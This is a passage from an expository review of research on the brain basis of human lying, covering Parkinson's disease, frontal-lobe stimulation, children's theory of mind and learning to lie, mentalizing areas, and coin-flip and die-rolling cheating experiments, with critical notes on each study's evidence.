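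In a 2018 follow-up, again with 32 patients and 20 healthy people, the same research group gave participants a reason to lie. Each participant silently predicted whether a star would appear on the left or the right of a screen, saw where it appeared, and reported whether the prediction had been correct, which nobody could check. They did this 20 times, and could win a 500-yen book coupon by reporting more correct predictions than past participants had on average.

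Healthy participants claimed to be right 63.3 percent of the time, which was too often to be luck. Patients claimed to be right 51.7 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent that honest guessing would produce. Four of the healthy participants reported an improbably high number of successes, but only one patient did, which would not be surprising in a group of 32 honest people.

Falsely claiming a correct guess takes little planning, so difficulty producing lies is not an obvious explanation. The researchers suggested that the patients were less tempted by the reward, noting that scores on a short test of frontal lobe function did not predict how many successes patients reported. This evidence is weak because the patients averaged 16.7 out of 18 on the test, with little variation, and honest guessing alone would produce most of the variation in their reported successes, which left little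 relationship to find. The patients were also on their usual medication, which the researchers acknowledged could explain the whole effect.

Other patients seem to be less honest than average. *Human moral decision-making through the lens of Parkinson's disease* (2021), a review of this research, describes one group of patients who deceive less than healthy people, which it links to low dopamine activity. It describes another group who deceive more, which it links to high dopamine activity, often in patients who also have impulse control disorders. The findings may differ partly because the studies that found unusual honesty gave patients tasks in which they could deceive, while those that found more cheating looked at personality traits linked to deception.

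Studies of Parkinson's disease cannot show which brain region people need for lying, because the disease affects many regions at once. Patients with more advanced disease may have low metabolism in several regions, poorer memory and less interest in rewards. If they also lie badly, scans can show which regions' metabolism varies with that difficulty, but not which region causes it.

The trouble may begin outside the prefrontal cortex. *Cognitive deficits and striato-frontal dopamine release in Parkinson's disease* reports that early-stage patients released less dopamine than healthy people in the caudate, a structure deep in the brain, but a normal amount in the medial prefrontal cortex. Their executive problems might therefore start in the caudate and affect the frontal lobes through its connections. Other researchers have linked low metabolism in the right DLPFC to patients' difficulty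 with shifting attention in a letter task that involved no lying, so low metabolism there is not specific to trouble with lying.

### Stimulating the frontal lobes

Brain stimulation can target a smaller area. In *Does the inferior frontal sulcus play a functional role in deception?*, Verschuere, Schuhmann and Sack (2012) stimulated a groove in the lower outer part of the right frontal lobe. They had good reason to expect an effect there, because people with more damage to the neighboring cortex do worse on the stop-signal task, and stimulating the same groove had made healthy people worse at stopping in an earlier experiment.

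The researchers used a scan of each participant's brain to position a magnetic coil over the groove. They then gave theta-burst stimulation, which delivers five rapid bursts of magnetic pulses per second and can reduce activity in the cortex beneath the coil for up to an hour. On another day, the same people received sham stimulation from a coil that clicked but produced no magnetic field. Before and after each session, the 26 participants answered questions about what they had done that day, lying or telling the truth according to a color. As usual, they were slower and made more mistakes when they lied. Real stimulation did not detectably change how much lying slowed them down or how many more mistakes they made.

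This result counts against the idea that people need the right inferior frontal sulcus to hold back the truth, at least when they answer yes or no. The experiment is not decisive, because the researchers did not measure whether the stimulation had reduced activity in the cortex, and the same kind of stimulation can increase activity in some people. The study may also have been too small to detect a modest effect. Another possibility is that stopping a movement at the sound of a tone is a different process from giving the opposite answer to a question.

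Sánchez, Masip and Gómez-Ariza (2020), in *Both High Cognitive Load and Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation*, passed a weak electric current through the scalp over the left or right inferior frontal cortex. Meanwhile, participants read general-knowledge statements aloud, judged them truthfully or falsely as instructed, and tried to remember the last word of each. The number of words to remember rose from two to five. The researchers analyzed data from 113 people, including a sham group who received current for only 30 seconds.

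In the sham group, participants gave the required answer on 97 percent of truthful trials and 86 percent of deceptive ones. As the memory task got harder, truthful answers became slightly less accurate, while the change in deceptive answers could have been due to chance. At the hardest level, the two no longer differed reliably in accuracy. The researchers had expected the harder task to reduce accuracy more for lies than for truthful answers.

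The current also seemed to affect truths more than lies. When the memory task was within their capacity, people who received a current meant to excite the right inferior frontal cortex gave the required answer on 90 percent of truthful trials, compared with 100 percent in the sham group. When lying, they gave the required answer about as often as the sham group did. But the evidence for this difference is weak. It emerged only after the researchers left two of the five groups out of the analysis, and even then the test of whether stimulation affected truths and lies differently narrowly missed statistical significance. The easiest level also had only four truthful statements, so one mistake lowered a person's truthful score at that level by 25 percentage points.

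Earlier stimulation studies contradict one another. Verschuere and colleagues describe one in which an excitatory current over the DLPFC made lying harder and another in which it made lying easier. In a third, an inhibitory current over the anterior prefrontal cortex made lying easier. Sánchez and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that included four studies of deception and found an average effect close to zero (d = −0.06). The studies stimulated different places and measured different things, so real effects in opposite directions could have canceled out in the average. Still, researchers have not found a part of the frontal lobes whose disruption reliably makes people unable to lie.

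### Which lies need executive control

Most lies probably require some executive control, because liars have to keep their aim in mind and avoid giving the true answer, but the amount may often be small. If lies used much more of a limited supply of executive control than honest answers do, a demanding second task should slow lies more than truths. Verschuere, Köbis and colleagues tested this in *Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying?* (2018) by pooling 21 studies with 792 participants. They found that people were consistently faster to tell the truth than to lie, but found no evidence that extra mental load widened the gap. Honest answers also take effort, so the second task may interfere with both about equally.

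Executive control probably matters most when people invent a lie on the spot, have several false answers to choose from, and face a listener who already knows some of the facts. A man who falsely calls in sick has to work harder if his boss asks which doctor he saw. A one-word denial requires much less control. A well-rehearsed story may also be easier, but there is too little evidence on practice to be sure.

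Lies that people choose to tell may also take less effort than the instructed lies in most experiments. In the first two experiments in *Telling Lies*, people either named the color of a square or claimed it was a different color. Lying slowed them less when they chose whether to lie than when the experimenter told them to. Experiments with instructed lies may therefore exaggerate how much executive control everyday lies require.

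## Modelling the listener

The man who says he was ill at home also has to think about his boss. If a colleague has told the boss about meeting him at the cinema, his story will fail even if he tells it smoothly. To choose a lie that will work, he needs some idea of what the boss knows, what excuse the boss will accept, and whether the boss is suspicious. Working this out is called mentalizing, though researchers who study children usually call it theory of mind.

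People can give false answers without modelling a listener. When the students in Schnuerch's experiment saw the word "chair" after a cue to lie, they only had to classify it as clothing, with nobody to fool. *Neural correlates of deception in social contexts in normally developing children* (Yokota, Taki and colleagues, 2013) cites evidence that children of three and a half can hold back a fact and say something false without meaning to mislead anyone. According to the earlier work it reviews, children start to mentalize at about four and can deceive another person at about five.

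In a simple enough game, people can deceive without much mentalizing. *Deceptive behaviour in autism* reports that six of 14 autistic adolescents and adults (43 percent) passed a test of deception, but only two of those six could correctly predict where their opponent would look for the hidden object. When there are two hiding places and the opponent is trusting, a player can win just by indicating the wrong one. That strategy would not be enough for the man to deceive his boss, who may know some of the facts and can ask more questions.

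### Brain areas for understanding other people

Three areas come up most often in research on mentalizing, which people also do when they are not lying. The temporoparietal junction (TPJ) lies above and behind the ear, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. The medial prefrontal cortex is on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, and the precuneus is on the inner surface of the parietal lobes. Yokota and colleagues say that earlier studies linked the TPJ to reading people's intentions from their actions, the medial prefrontal cortex to inferring their thoughts, and the precuneus to taking their perspective.

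People also use these areas when they judge whether others are lying. Harada (2009) scanned 18 people as they read short stories and judged whether someone was lying, whether someone had behaved morally, or, as a control, what gender someone was. The left TPJ and the medial prefrontal cortex were more active when participants judged lying or morality than when they judged gender.

The TPJ may not be specific to thinking about people. In *A nexus model of the temporal–parietal junction*, Carter and Huettel (2013) present evidence that attention, memory, language and social processing all converge there, and propose that new functions arise where they overlap. Stimulation studies have not settled the matter. In *Causal role of temporo-parietal junction for social behavior*, Soutschek and Mattes note that researchers still disagree about which aspects of social behavior the area controls.

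This makes the inferior parietal activity that recurs in the pooled maps of lying hard to interpret. The inferior parietal lobule borders the TPJ and partly overlaps with it, so the activity could come from mentalizing, which would explain why Christ and colleagues could not match it to executive control. It could also come from attention or memory.

### Lying to someone in the scanner

Lisofsky and colleagues investigated the social explanation in a 2014 meta-analysis. According to *The Role of Cognition in Dishonest Behavior*, they pooled 22 fMRI studies and 2 that used positron emission tomography (PET), which tracks a radioactive tracer in the body. Meier and colleagues explain that Lisofsky's team added more realistic and interactive tasks to those in Christ's earlier pool, but the overall map of brain activity hardly changed.

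Lisofsky's team also suggested that the anterior cingulate responds more when deception is social because people feel more conflict when others especially expect them to be honest. *The neural basis of deception in strategic interactions* (Volz, Vogeley and colleagues, 2015) drew partly on their meta-analysis to predict that deceiving another person would also engage the right TPJ and the temporal pole, the front tip of the temporal lobe. Comparing studies can't isolate the effect of a listener, though, because interactive tasks often also involve money and a free choice about whether to lie.

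Volz and colleagues tested their prediction by scanning 34 people while they played a game for money. In each of 90 rounds, the person in the scanner, called the sender, saw how much two options, red and blue, would pay each player. The sender then told the other player, the receiver, which color was better for the receiver, in a message that could be true or false. The receiver, a real person elsewhere on campus, later chose a color knowing only what the message said. After each message, the sender reported which color they expected the receiver to choose.

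Answers to this last question revealed that a sender who expects disbelief can mislead the receiver by telling the truth, like a general who announces the real site of an attack hoping that the enemy will defend somewhere else. When the two players' interests conflicted, senders lied in 61 percent of rounds. When they told the truth in those rounds, they expected the receiver not to follow the message 59 percent of the time.

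The right TPJ and the precuneus were more active when senders tried to mislead the receiver, whether with a lie or with the truth, than when they told the truth and expected the receiver to follow it. The TPJ on both sides of the brain was also more active during misleading truths than during lies. Its activity therefore fits better with the effort of predicting what the receiver will believe than with a response to falsehood itself. That effort is greater when the sender hopes to be disbelieved.

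The evidence is still fairly weak. When Volz and colleagues combined both kinds of deception, the region of the TPJ that stood out was only 108 cubic millimeters, the volume of a cube less than 5 millimeters across. They also did not correct for testing many points in the brain, which they considered unnecessary with their Bayesian method. Senders who told the plain truth also had to predict the receiver's choice, so any difference in mentalizing was one of degree.

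Yokota and colleagues varied lying and social demands separately in an experiment with children aged eight and nine. In the scanner, the children watched a cartoon in which a girl or a witch smiled at one fruit and looked at another with disgust. A curtain then blocked the character's view while the fruits jumped into two boxes. The children had to tell the girl the truth and deceive the witch. Some questions required them to remember the character's preference, such as "Is my favorite fruit in the pink box?" Others named a fruit, such as "Is the apple in the blue box?"

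The right precuneus was more active for questions about preferences, whether the children lied or told the truth. The right inferior parietal lobule was more active for lies, whatever the kind of question, although this effect narrowly missed the usual statistical threshold. The researchers had expected lying to affect activity in the medial prefrontal cortex more in the social condition than in the less social one, but they found no such interaction in any region. Lying also slowed responses by similar amounts in the two conditions, adding 0.27 seconds to answers about preferences and 0.35 seconds to the others.

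The lack of an interaction fits the idea that children combine two separate abilities, whereas an interaction might have suggested that social lying needs its own process. However, the researchers scanned 28 children but could analyze only 10, because 12 made too many mistakes and 6 moved too much. With so few children, they could easily have missed an interaction. The children also had to fool a witch in both conditions. The social questions added the task of reading a preference from a face, which is different from tracking what the witch believed.

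### Children who learn to lie

Brain scans can't show whether lying requires mentalizing. Experiments with children provide more direct evidence, because children start lying at about the age when they are learning how other minds work.

Psychologists often test this understanding with a false-belief task. They show a child a pencil box, reveal that it contains something else, and ask what someone who hasn't looked inside will think it contains. A child who answers "pencils" understands that other people can believe something false. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, note that in early studies older preschoolers consistently passed these tasks while younger children failed, though later researchers found some understanding in three-year-olds.

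Some children tell lies before they can reliably pass false-belief tests. In a 1989 experiment by Lewis and colleagues, 29 of 33 three-year-olds peeked at a toy when told not to, and 38 percent of those who peeked lied about it. *Peeking and lying in the temptation resistance paradigm in 2.5-year-olds* suggests that the youngest children's lies may be impulsive. A child can say "no" to avoid trouble without thinking about what the adult will believe.

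In *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie*, Ding, Wellman and colleagues (2015) tested whether teaching children about other minds would lead them to deceive. The Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others' Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie* describes the procedure. Each child hid a candy under one of two cups while a researcher's eyes were closed. The researcher then asked where it was and chose whichever cup the child pointed to. Children could keep their favorite sticker only if they won 10 candies, so they had a reason to point to the empty cup. The researchers selected 42 children, about three years old, who had told the truth in all 10 rounds.

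The researchers then randomly assigned the children to two groups. One group learned about mental states, with exercises that included the pencil box. The control group learned about physical concepts such as quantity. Both had six sessions, one every other day. Afterwards, only the mental-states group improved on theory-of-mind tasks. These children were also more likely than the control group to lie in the hiding game, and this difference lasted for more than a month.

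Because the children were randomly assigned to their training, this is much stronger evidence than a correlation, which might arise because children who understand other minds well are older or cleverer. The researchers also controlled for differences in IQ and executive function. Both groups played the game, so practice at it is not a good explanation either. This matters because children can discover deception through play. Neuroscience News' *Watching Children Learn How to Lie* describes children who played a similar game over 10 days. Some worked out how to deceive on the first day, while others were still losing at the end.

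The experiment suggests that lying relies at least partly on a general ability. A child who understands that someone else can be mistaken can use this to explain a surprise, correct a misunderstanding or lie to win a sticker. If lying came from a dedicated system that developed independently, it's not obvious why lessons about other minds would lead children to start lying. Such a system could still exist and depend on theory of mind for information, but the results can be explained without one.

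It is less clear which part of the training mattered. A pencil box with something else inside is a trick, so it may have given some children the idea of playing one. The most useful lesson may also have been simpler than false belief. *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function* (Zhao, Shang and colleagues, 2021) tested 97 children three times, about four months apart. Children who understood that other people may not know what they themselves know were more likely to go on to lie, as were children who understood that people can want different things and children with better inhibitory control. Neither false-belief understanding nor working memory predicted later lying. In the hiding game, a child who realizes that the researcher doesn't know where the candy is may already understand enough to try pointing to the wrong cup.

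More complicated lies may require a better understanding of the listener's mind. *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors* cites evidence that understanding false beliefs predicts whether children lie, while understanding beliefs about beliefs predicts whether they avoid giving themselves away afterwards. For example, a child who denies peeking at a toy has to remember that naming it would make the adult think she had looked. But the same review describes the findings as mixed, and two meta-analyses from 2021 found only small correlations between theory of mind and lying. In one guessing game, preschoolers with higher theory-of-mind scores were less likely to cheat.

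Other training experiments support Ding and colleagues' result. The review of deception in autism describes one in which autistic children and adolescents who were taught about false beliefs became better at a deception game than others who had no training. In *Advanced theory of mind and children's prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2024) taught 32 older children more advanced theory of mind in four conversation sessions and compared them with an active control group of 34. The trained children were more likely to tell prosocial lies, such as white lies to spare someone's feelings, but the effect had faded six months later.

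Learning to lie may also help children understand other people. In a 2018 experiment, Ding and colleagues trained children to deceive in the hiding game and found that their theory of mind improved. Lying may therefore be one way children practice mentalizing, which would make the two even harder to separate.

### Lying when someone might find out

Adults have to consider what other people will think of them as well as whether a lie will work. *Reputation risk during dishonest social decision-making modulates anterior insular and cingulate cortex* describes a card game in which an opponent picked one of two covered cards, and only the participant could see whether it won or lost money. The participant then reported the result truthfully or reversed it. In some rounds nobody would learn whether the report was true, and in others the opponent might find out.

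The researchers analyzed brain activity during free choices in 22 people. Lies produced more activity than truths in several familiar areas, including the anterior cingulate and the anterior insula on both sides. In one part of the left anterior insula, the difference was larger when the opponent might find out. The researchers suggested that people who risk their reputation need more emotional processing and more control. If so, social context affects brain activity during lying outside the areas usually linked to mentalizing.

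The TPJ did not stand out, but the researchers would have had difficulty detecting any role it played because they searched only in areas that were more active during free choices than during instructed ones. If participants thought about their opponent equally in both, the search would have excluded the areas they used to do so.

Zheltyakova, Korotkov and colleagues (2024), in *To lie or to tell the truth?*, looked at what happens just before people choose to lie. They analyzed scans of 23 people who saw an arrow pointing up or down and told an opponent its direction. The opponent then agreed or disagreed. Players won money if the opponent agreed with a false statement or disagreed with a true one, so they could mislead it by lying or by telling the truth. The players knew the opponent was a computer and thought it was learning to predict their choices, but its answers were random.

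The researchers compared players' brain activity as they read the opponent's response before lying in the next round with their activity before telling the truth. The left anterior cingulate, the left anterior insula and part of the right TPJ, among other areas, were more active before lies. The next arrow had not yet appeared, so players had no true answer to hold back. They may have been working out what the computer would expect.

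Other explanations are possible. Players saw the response for half a second and the money they had won or lost for another half second, and the next round began 0.5 to 2.5 seconds later. Blood flow changes slowly, so the analysis may not have completely separated activity during the feedback from activity during the next decision. Activity in the right TPJ was also below baseline before both lies and truths, though less so before lies. Players were trying to mislead the computer in both cases, so it isn't obvious why lies should have required more mentalizing. Volz and colleagues found more TPJ activity when people misled someone with the truth. The two studies measured activity at different moments, but together their results don't support a simple rule for how the TPJ responds to false statements.

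### When nobody is listening

In most scanner tasks, participants have no real listener, and nothing depends on whether anyone believes them. Schnuerch and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions made students lie "somewhat artificially". People in such tasks have little reason to mentalize, so brain maps that pool many of these tasks probably underestimate how much mentalizing contributes to everyday lies.

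The audience can affect the results. In *When Pinocchio's nose does not grow*, Sip, Carmel and colleagues (2013) tested whether people's brain activity during a mock-crime task depended on whether they believed a lie detector was on. According to *Deception research today*, the difference in activity between lies and truths was larger in several brain areas when they believed it was. They may have thought harder about how they would appear, but they may also have been more anxious or tried harder.

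A listener does not have to be present, or even human, for people to mentalize. Participants in the reputation study were unknowingly playing against a computer, but believing they had an opponent was enough. People in simpler tasks may likewise imagine that the experimenter is judging their answers. This could explain some of the inferior parietal activity in studies with no obvious listener, but few researchers ask participants what they were thinking about.

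More realistic tasks would still need a suitable honest comparison. An innocent suspect who wants a skeptical detective to believe a true alibi also has to consider what the detective knows and which details will sound convincing. If researchers compare a liar facing that detective with someone giving a routine true answer, they may find more TPJ activity simply because the liar has more reason to think about the listener.

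## Choosing whether to lie

Being able to lie is different from being willing to. The man who skipped work may be able to invent an illness, keep his story straight and guess what his boss will believe, and still decide to admit that he went to the cinema. Experiments with instructed lies mostly test ability. To study willingness, researchers give people a chance to gain money by lying, make it seem that nobody will know, and let them choose.

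In most of these experiments, people lie by misreporting a result, such as whether they guessed a coin flip correctly. They have almost no story to invent and often no particular person to fool, so the experiments reveal little about how people construct a lie. They are better at measuring how people weigh money against honesty.

### Willpower or default

In *Patterns of neural activity associated with honest and dishonest moral decisions*, Greene and Paxton (2009) set out two rival accounts of why people stay honest when they could gain by lying. On the willpower account ("Will"), honest people feel tempted and resist, much as they might turn down a small reward now to get a larger one later. On the default account ("Grace"), honest people don't feel tempted. In a survey by Greene and Paxton, ordinary people tended to favor the willpower account.

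The two accounts lead to different predictions about what happens when an honest person passes up money they could have gained by lying. If honesty takes willpower, the person should respond more slowly, with more activity in areas that support executive control, such as the anterior cingulate cortex and the dorsolateral and ventrolateral prefrontal cortex. If honesty is the default, neither should happen. In some versions of the default account, lying requires executive control because liars have to override an honest impulse.

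Experiments on behavior alone have supported both accounts. *Cognitive control increases honesty in cheaters* (Speer, Smidts and Boksem, 2020) cites studies in which people cheated more when short of sleep or worn out by demanding tasks, as the willpower account predicts, and one in which people cheated less while holding a lot in memory, as the default account predicts. Time pressure has made people more honest in some studies and less honest in others. Some of the disagreement may depend on whom the lie harms. *Overriding a moral default for honesty or dishonesty* (Abe, 2020) describes a meta-analysis suggesting that people's first impulse is to lie for gain only when the lie harms no particular person.

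### Guessing coin flips for money

Greene and Paxton told participants that they were studying whether people can predict the future. They also said that people might predict better in private, so the chance to cheat looked like an accidental flaw in the experiment. In each round, the person in the scanner guessed the result of a computerized coin flip, winning between $3 and $7 for a correct guess and losing the same amount for a wrong one. In some rounds, participants recorded their guess in advance, so they could not cheat. In others, they kept the guess to themselves and afterwards reported whether it had been right.

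The researchers analyzed data from 35 people. Fourteen claimed to have guessed correctly in at least 69 percent of the rounds where they could cheat, which would happen by luck to fewer than one honest person in a thousand. This dishonest group claimed an average of 84 percent correct. If they really guessed right half the time and reported every win, they lied in about two-thirds of the rounds they lost. The 14 people who claimed the fewest wins averaged 52 percent and made up the honest group. The other seven were too hard to classify.

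Honest people took 556 milliseconds to report a loss they could have lied about, and 580 milliseconds to report one when they could not cheat. The difference could have been due to chance. The researchers also found no extra brain activity when these people passed up the money, even after relaxing the statistical threshold and searching only the areas that had been active in the dishonest group. All 14 honest people said afterwards that they had realized they could cheat.

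The dishonest group, by contrast, took 800 milliseconds to admit a loss they could have lied about, compared with 611 when they couldn't cheat. Admitting these losses also came with more activity in the anterior cingulate, the dorsolateral and ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, and the right parietal lobe. When they claimed a win, they were about as fast as in rounds where they couldn't cheat, but the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was more active on both sides of the brain.

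These results support the default account, at least for people who behave honestly throughout. A finding of no extra activity in 14 people is weak evidence, but the researchers also compared the groups directly and confirmed that they differed in the right DLPFC and the anterior cingulate. Greene and Paxton acknowledge another possible explanation, that the honest participants may have struggled with temptation early on and then stopped feeling it. These participants might also have exerted the same control in every round, in which case subtracting one kind of round from the other would hide it.

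The dishonest group's results look more consistent with the willpower account, since these people seemed to work hardest when they told the truth. Greene and Paxton call this "limited honesty" and argue that the default account was meant only for consistently honest people. National Geographic's *Will vs. Grace* questions this distinction. If the default account covers only people who never cheat, it doesn't really compete with the willpower account, because each could be right about different people.

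The coin-flip task also cannot identify individual lies. By the earlier estimate, about 40 percent of the dishonest group's claimed wins were lies, so the extra DLPFC activity during claimed wins might come from lying, from trying not to lie, or from deciding whether to lie. Greene and Paxton think deciding may be the simplest explanation, because the activity appeared whether people claimed a win or admitted a loss. They also had to exclude four people who reported too few losses to analyze, so the results may not apply to people who cheat at almost every opportunity.

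Activity in five regions accounted for 79 percent of the variation in how many wins people claimed. This figure is probably too high, because the researchers started with 20 candidate measures for 35 people, kept those that fitted best, and did not test the result on anyone new.

### The pull of the money

People may also differ in how much the money tempts them. The nucleus accumbens, a small structure deep in the brain, becomes more active when people expect a reward. Abe describes a 2014 study with Greene in which people whose nucleus accumbens responded more strongly to an expected reward tended to be more dishonest in a separate task. Because the brain response was measured outside the honesty task, it could not simply have been excitement about money that people had just decided to take by cheating.

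Abe uses this result to connect the two accounts. People who respond weakly to rewards may be honest without effort, while those who respond strongly may need control to stay honest. Some people may also cheat without much effort. In another study Abe cites, prisoners with more psychopathic traits took less time to decide to cheat and showed less activity in the anterior cingulate as they did so, perhaps because cheating troubled them less.

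Speer and colleagues also found a link with the nucleus accumbens in 40 people, but its response was stronger in frequent cheaters only while they were deciding. When participants first saw how much money was at stake, the response had no detectable relationship with how much they later cheated. This only partly matches the 2014 result, which linked dishonesty to reward responses outside any moral choice. Frequent cheaters may also have had more activity during the decision because they were about to claim the money.

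In *Unfolding the Spatial and Temporal Neural Processing of Making Dishonest Choices* (Sun, Lee and colleagues, 2016), 25 people could choose to be dishonest in a game involving money. The anterior insula and the striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, were more active during dishonest choices than honest ones. The striatum also responds to money earned honestly, so its greater activity isn't evidence of a process specific to lying.

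Lying may feel unpleasant, and the unpleasantness may wear off. Garrett and colleagues reported in 2016 that the response of the amygdala, a structure involved in emotion, fell as people's self-serving lies grew. Each lie may make the next one more comfortable, but the finding is a correlation and doesn't establish that the weaker response caused the bigger lies. Emotional responses often fade with repetition even when no one is lying.

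### Lies that researchers can identify

Speer and colleagues used a task in which people could choose to cheat and the researchers could tell when they did. They showed participants pairs of cartoon pictures for six seconds, said that each pair had three differences, and asked whether the participant had found all three. Half of the 144 pairs had three differences. The other 72 had only one or two, so anyone who said "yes" to those was claiming to have found differences that weren't there. Each "yes" earned 5, 20 or 40 cents, and participants didn't have to point the differences out. Someone who never cheated would earn about €7.50, and someone who always did would earn about €35.

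On average, people cheated on 26 percent of their chances, but the rate varied widely between people, and the median was only 14 percent. Seven of the 40 cheated just once or twice, while two cheated on all but one or two chances. People cheated on 36 percent of pairs that had two differences and 16 percent of those that had one, a gap Speer and colleagues attribute to the lie being smaller when there were two. Some of these answers may have been honest mistakes, since people who have found two differences and expect a third may think they have seen one. The researchers tested the pictures in advance to make such mistakes less likely. Surprisingly, people didn't cheat more when the reward was larger.

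More honest participants had more activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, the posterior cingulate cortex and both temporoparietal junctions when they had a chance to cheat. These areas overlap with those used for mentalizing. The task had no obvious victim whose feelings participants might consider, so Speer and colleagues think honest participants were thinking about themselves and what cheating would imply about them. That is plausible, though participants could also have imagined what the experimenter would think.

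Frequent cheaters had more activity in the anterior cingulate and the left inferior frontal gyrus when they decided to be honest. The inferior frontal gyrus is part of the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, and people use it to stop themselves from responding. Greater activity there was associated with a lower chance of cheating on that pair of pictures in frequent cheaters, but a higher chance in people who were mostly honest. Speer and colleagues concluded that control helps people override their "moral default", whether that default is to cheat or to be honest, so the willpower account fits cheaters and the default account fits honest people.

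The published figures suggest that the reversal applies to fewer people than this summary implies. In their statistical model, the effect of left inferior frontal activity on the log-odds of cheating is

0.422 − 0.382c

where c is how far a person's overall rate of cheating lies above the average, apparently in standard deviations. The effect is positive for an average participant and reaches zero when c is about 1.1. With an average of 26 percent and a standard deviation of 26 points, that means someone who cheated on about 55 percent of their chances. Only above that level did more activity go with more honesty. Most participants cheated much less than this, so the evidence about frequent cheaters comes from a small part of the sample.

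The researchers chose the region partly because its activity during honest and dishonest decisions varied with how much people cheated. They then tested for much the same relationship in the same people, which made them likely to find it. Their model predicted cheating better than chance on decisions held back from it, but the researchers had already used those decisions to choose the region. Repeating the study with new participants would provide more convincing evidence.

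People in another experiment were slower when they made the choice they usually avoided. In *Contribution of self- and other-regarding motives to (dis)honesty* (Shuster and Levy, 2020), 28 people could send another player a deceptive message that earned them more money and cost the other player some. They lied in 45 percent of rounds on average, with a range from 17 to 90 percent. Overall, they took 2.88 seconds to lie and 2.86 seconds to tell the truth. But frequent liars were slower to tell the truth, and mostly honest people were slower to lie. How often people lied correlated strongly (−0.8) with how much longer they took to lie than to tell the truth.

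People are slower to choose when they find the options almost equally attractive, and Shuster and Levy suggest this as an explanation that doesn't require anyone to override an impulse. Someone who is usually honest may lie only when the lie would pay unusually well and cost the other player little, and even then the decision is close. A frequent liar faces a close decision when telling the truth. In the picture task, inferior frontal activity may likewise have reflected difficult choices instead of suppressed defaults. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by comparing equally close decisions that do and don't follow a person's usual behavior.

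### Two kinds of override

Abe pointed out that the same area might be active in different ways when an honest person cheats and when a cheater is honest. A region's average activity can hide this difference, because two different patterns can have the same average. *Different Neural Mechanisms Underlie Non-habitual Honesty and Non-habitual Cheating* (Speer, Smidts and Boksem, 2021) reanalyzed the scans of the same 40 people to look for such a difference.

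Researchers split participants at the median amount of cheating into cheaters and honest people. They mapped how activity in each person's left inferior frontal gyrus differed when a cheater was honest or an honest person cheated. They trained a computer program on the maps of 30 people, used it to classify the other 10, and repeated this until it had classified everyone. The program was right 78 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. The upper part of the region was more active when cheaters were honest, and the lower part was more active when honest people cheated.

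In two checks, the program could not reliably tell cheaters from honest people when the researchers used the same comparison for everyone, or tell the two comparisons apart when they assigned them to people at random. The researchers suggest that the inferior frontal gyrus may process whether a person is following or breaking a moral norm, or that the two groups may simply be holding back different things, with cheaters resisting the money and honest people setting aside their wish to think well of themselves.

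There are reasons to be cautious about either interpretation. The median was 10 lies out of 72 chances, so someone who lied 15 times and was honest 57 times would count as a cheater, even though honesty was that person's usual behavior. The researchers also balanced the number of honest and dishonest decisions for each person, so the maps of the seven people who cheated once or twice depended on only one or two decisions of each kind. If the result holds up, it would mean that the brain activity behind a dishonest answer depends on how the person usually behaves, so it wouldn't reveal a pattern for lying in general.

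### What damage and stimulation do

Brain scans can't show whether people need any of these areas to be honest. In *Damage To Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Affects Tradeoffs Between Honesty And Self-Interest*, Zhu, Jenkins and colleagues (2014) had patients with brain damage play economic games in which a false message could earn more money. In healthy people, a reluctance to lie partly restrains this kind of selfishness. It restrained patients with DLPFC damage, mostly on the left side, less, and they were more willing to send false messages. Patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex showed no such change.

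The patients with DLPFC damage shared as much as other people did in a game where they divided money openly with a stranger, so they had not simply become greedier. Zhu and colleagues concluded that the damage affected only decisions that involved honesty. The comparison separates honesty from generosity, but not from other rules that people might break for money.

Maréchal, Cohn and colleagues (2017), in *Increasing honesty in humans with noninvasive brain stimulation*, tried to change honesty in healthy people. Their 145 participants each rolled a die ten times and typed the results into a computer, and nobody could check the rolls. Neuroscience News' *Brain Stimulation Influences Honest Behavior* explains that three of the six numbers paid 9 Swiss francs each time, so an honest person would earn 45 francs on average and someone who claimed a winning number on every roll would earn 90.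 While some participants did the task, the researchers passed a weak current through the scalp over the right DLPFC, intending to make the cells there more excitable.

The current reduced cheating by more than half. It didn't change how people handled risk, uncertain odds or delayed rewards in other decisions about money. It also didn't affect the roughly 8 percent of participants who cheated at every opportunity. The researchers think it influenced only people who felt torn between the money and being honest.

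The current seems to have made people less willing to lie for their own gain without affecting their ability to lie. In a second experiment with 156 people, Maréchal and colleagues found that stimulation reduced cheating when the money went to the participant but not when it went to someone else, although both cases required the same kind of false report. If the current had made lying harder, cheating would probably have fallen in both cases.

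The die-rolling experiment doesn't appear to have been directly replicated, and the closest later study found something rather different. In *Perturbation of Right Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex* (Hu, Philippe and colleagues, 2021), 119 people decided whether to accept a share of another player's winnings. The other player had won the money honestly in some rounds and by lying in others, in which case the share was in effect a bribe. One group received a current meant to excite the right DLPFC, one a current meant to inhibit it, and one a sham treatment.

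Both real currents made people more responsive to larger bribes. If exciting the area makes people more honest, the group given the excitatory current should have resisted bribes better. Taking a bribe is not the same as lying, because the other player has already told the lie, so the result doesn't directly contradict the Zurich finding. But it suggests that the direction of the current doesn't reliably predict its effect on behavior. Until other researchers repeat the die-rolling experiment, the reduction of more than half is promising but uncertain.

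### Poor liars and willing liars

The evidence from patients seems to conflict. Parkinson's patients with lower metabolism in the left DLPFC had more trouble lying on instruction, while Zhu's patients with DLPFC damage were more willing to lie for money. If people used this area only to lie, damage to it should have made Zhu's patients more honest, and if they used it only to stay honest, the Parkinson's patients should have found lying easy.

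The two tasks required people to keep different aims in mind. The Parkinson's patients had to remember to lie to one of four questioners, although the truth came to mind first, so a patient who lost track of that aim would tell the truth. In Zhu's games, nobody told the patients to lie. They had to weigh honesty against money, and a patient who gave honesty too little weight would lie. If people use the DLPFC to follow a rule or aim despite a competing impulse, impaired function there could produce both results.

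Researchers could test this explanation in patients with DLPFC damage, who should be both worse than healthy people at lying on instruction and more willing to lie for gain. If some patients have only the first problem and others only the second, the two results probably depend on different parts of the DLPFC, which is a large area.

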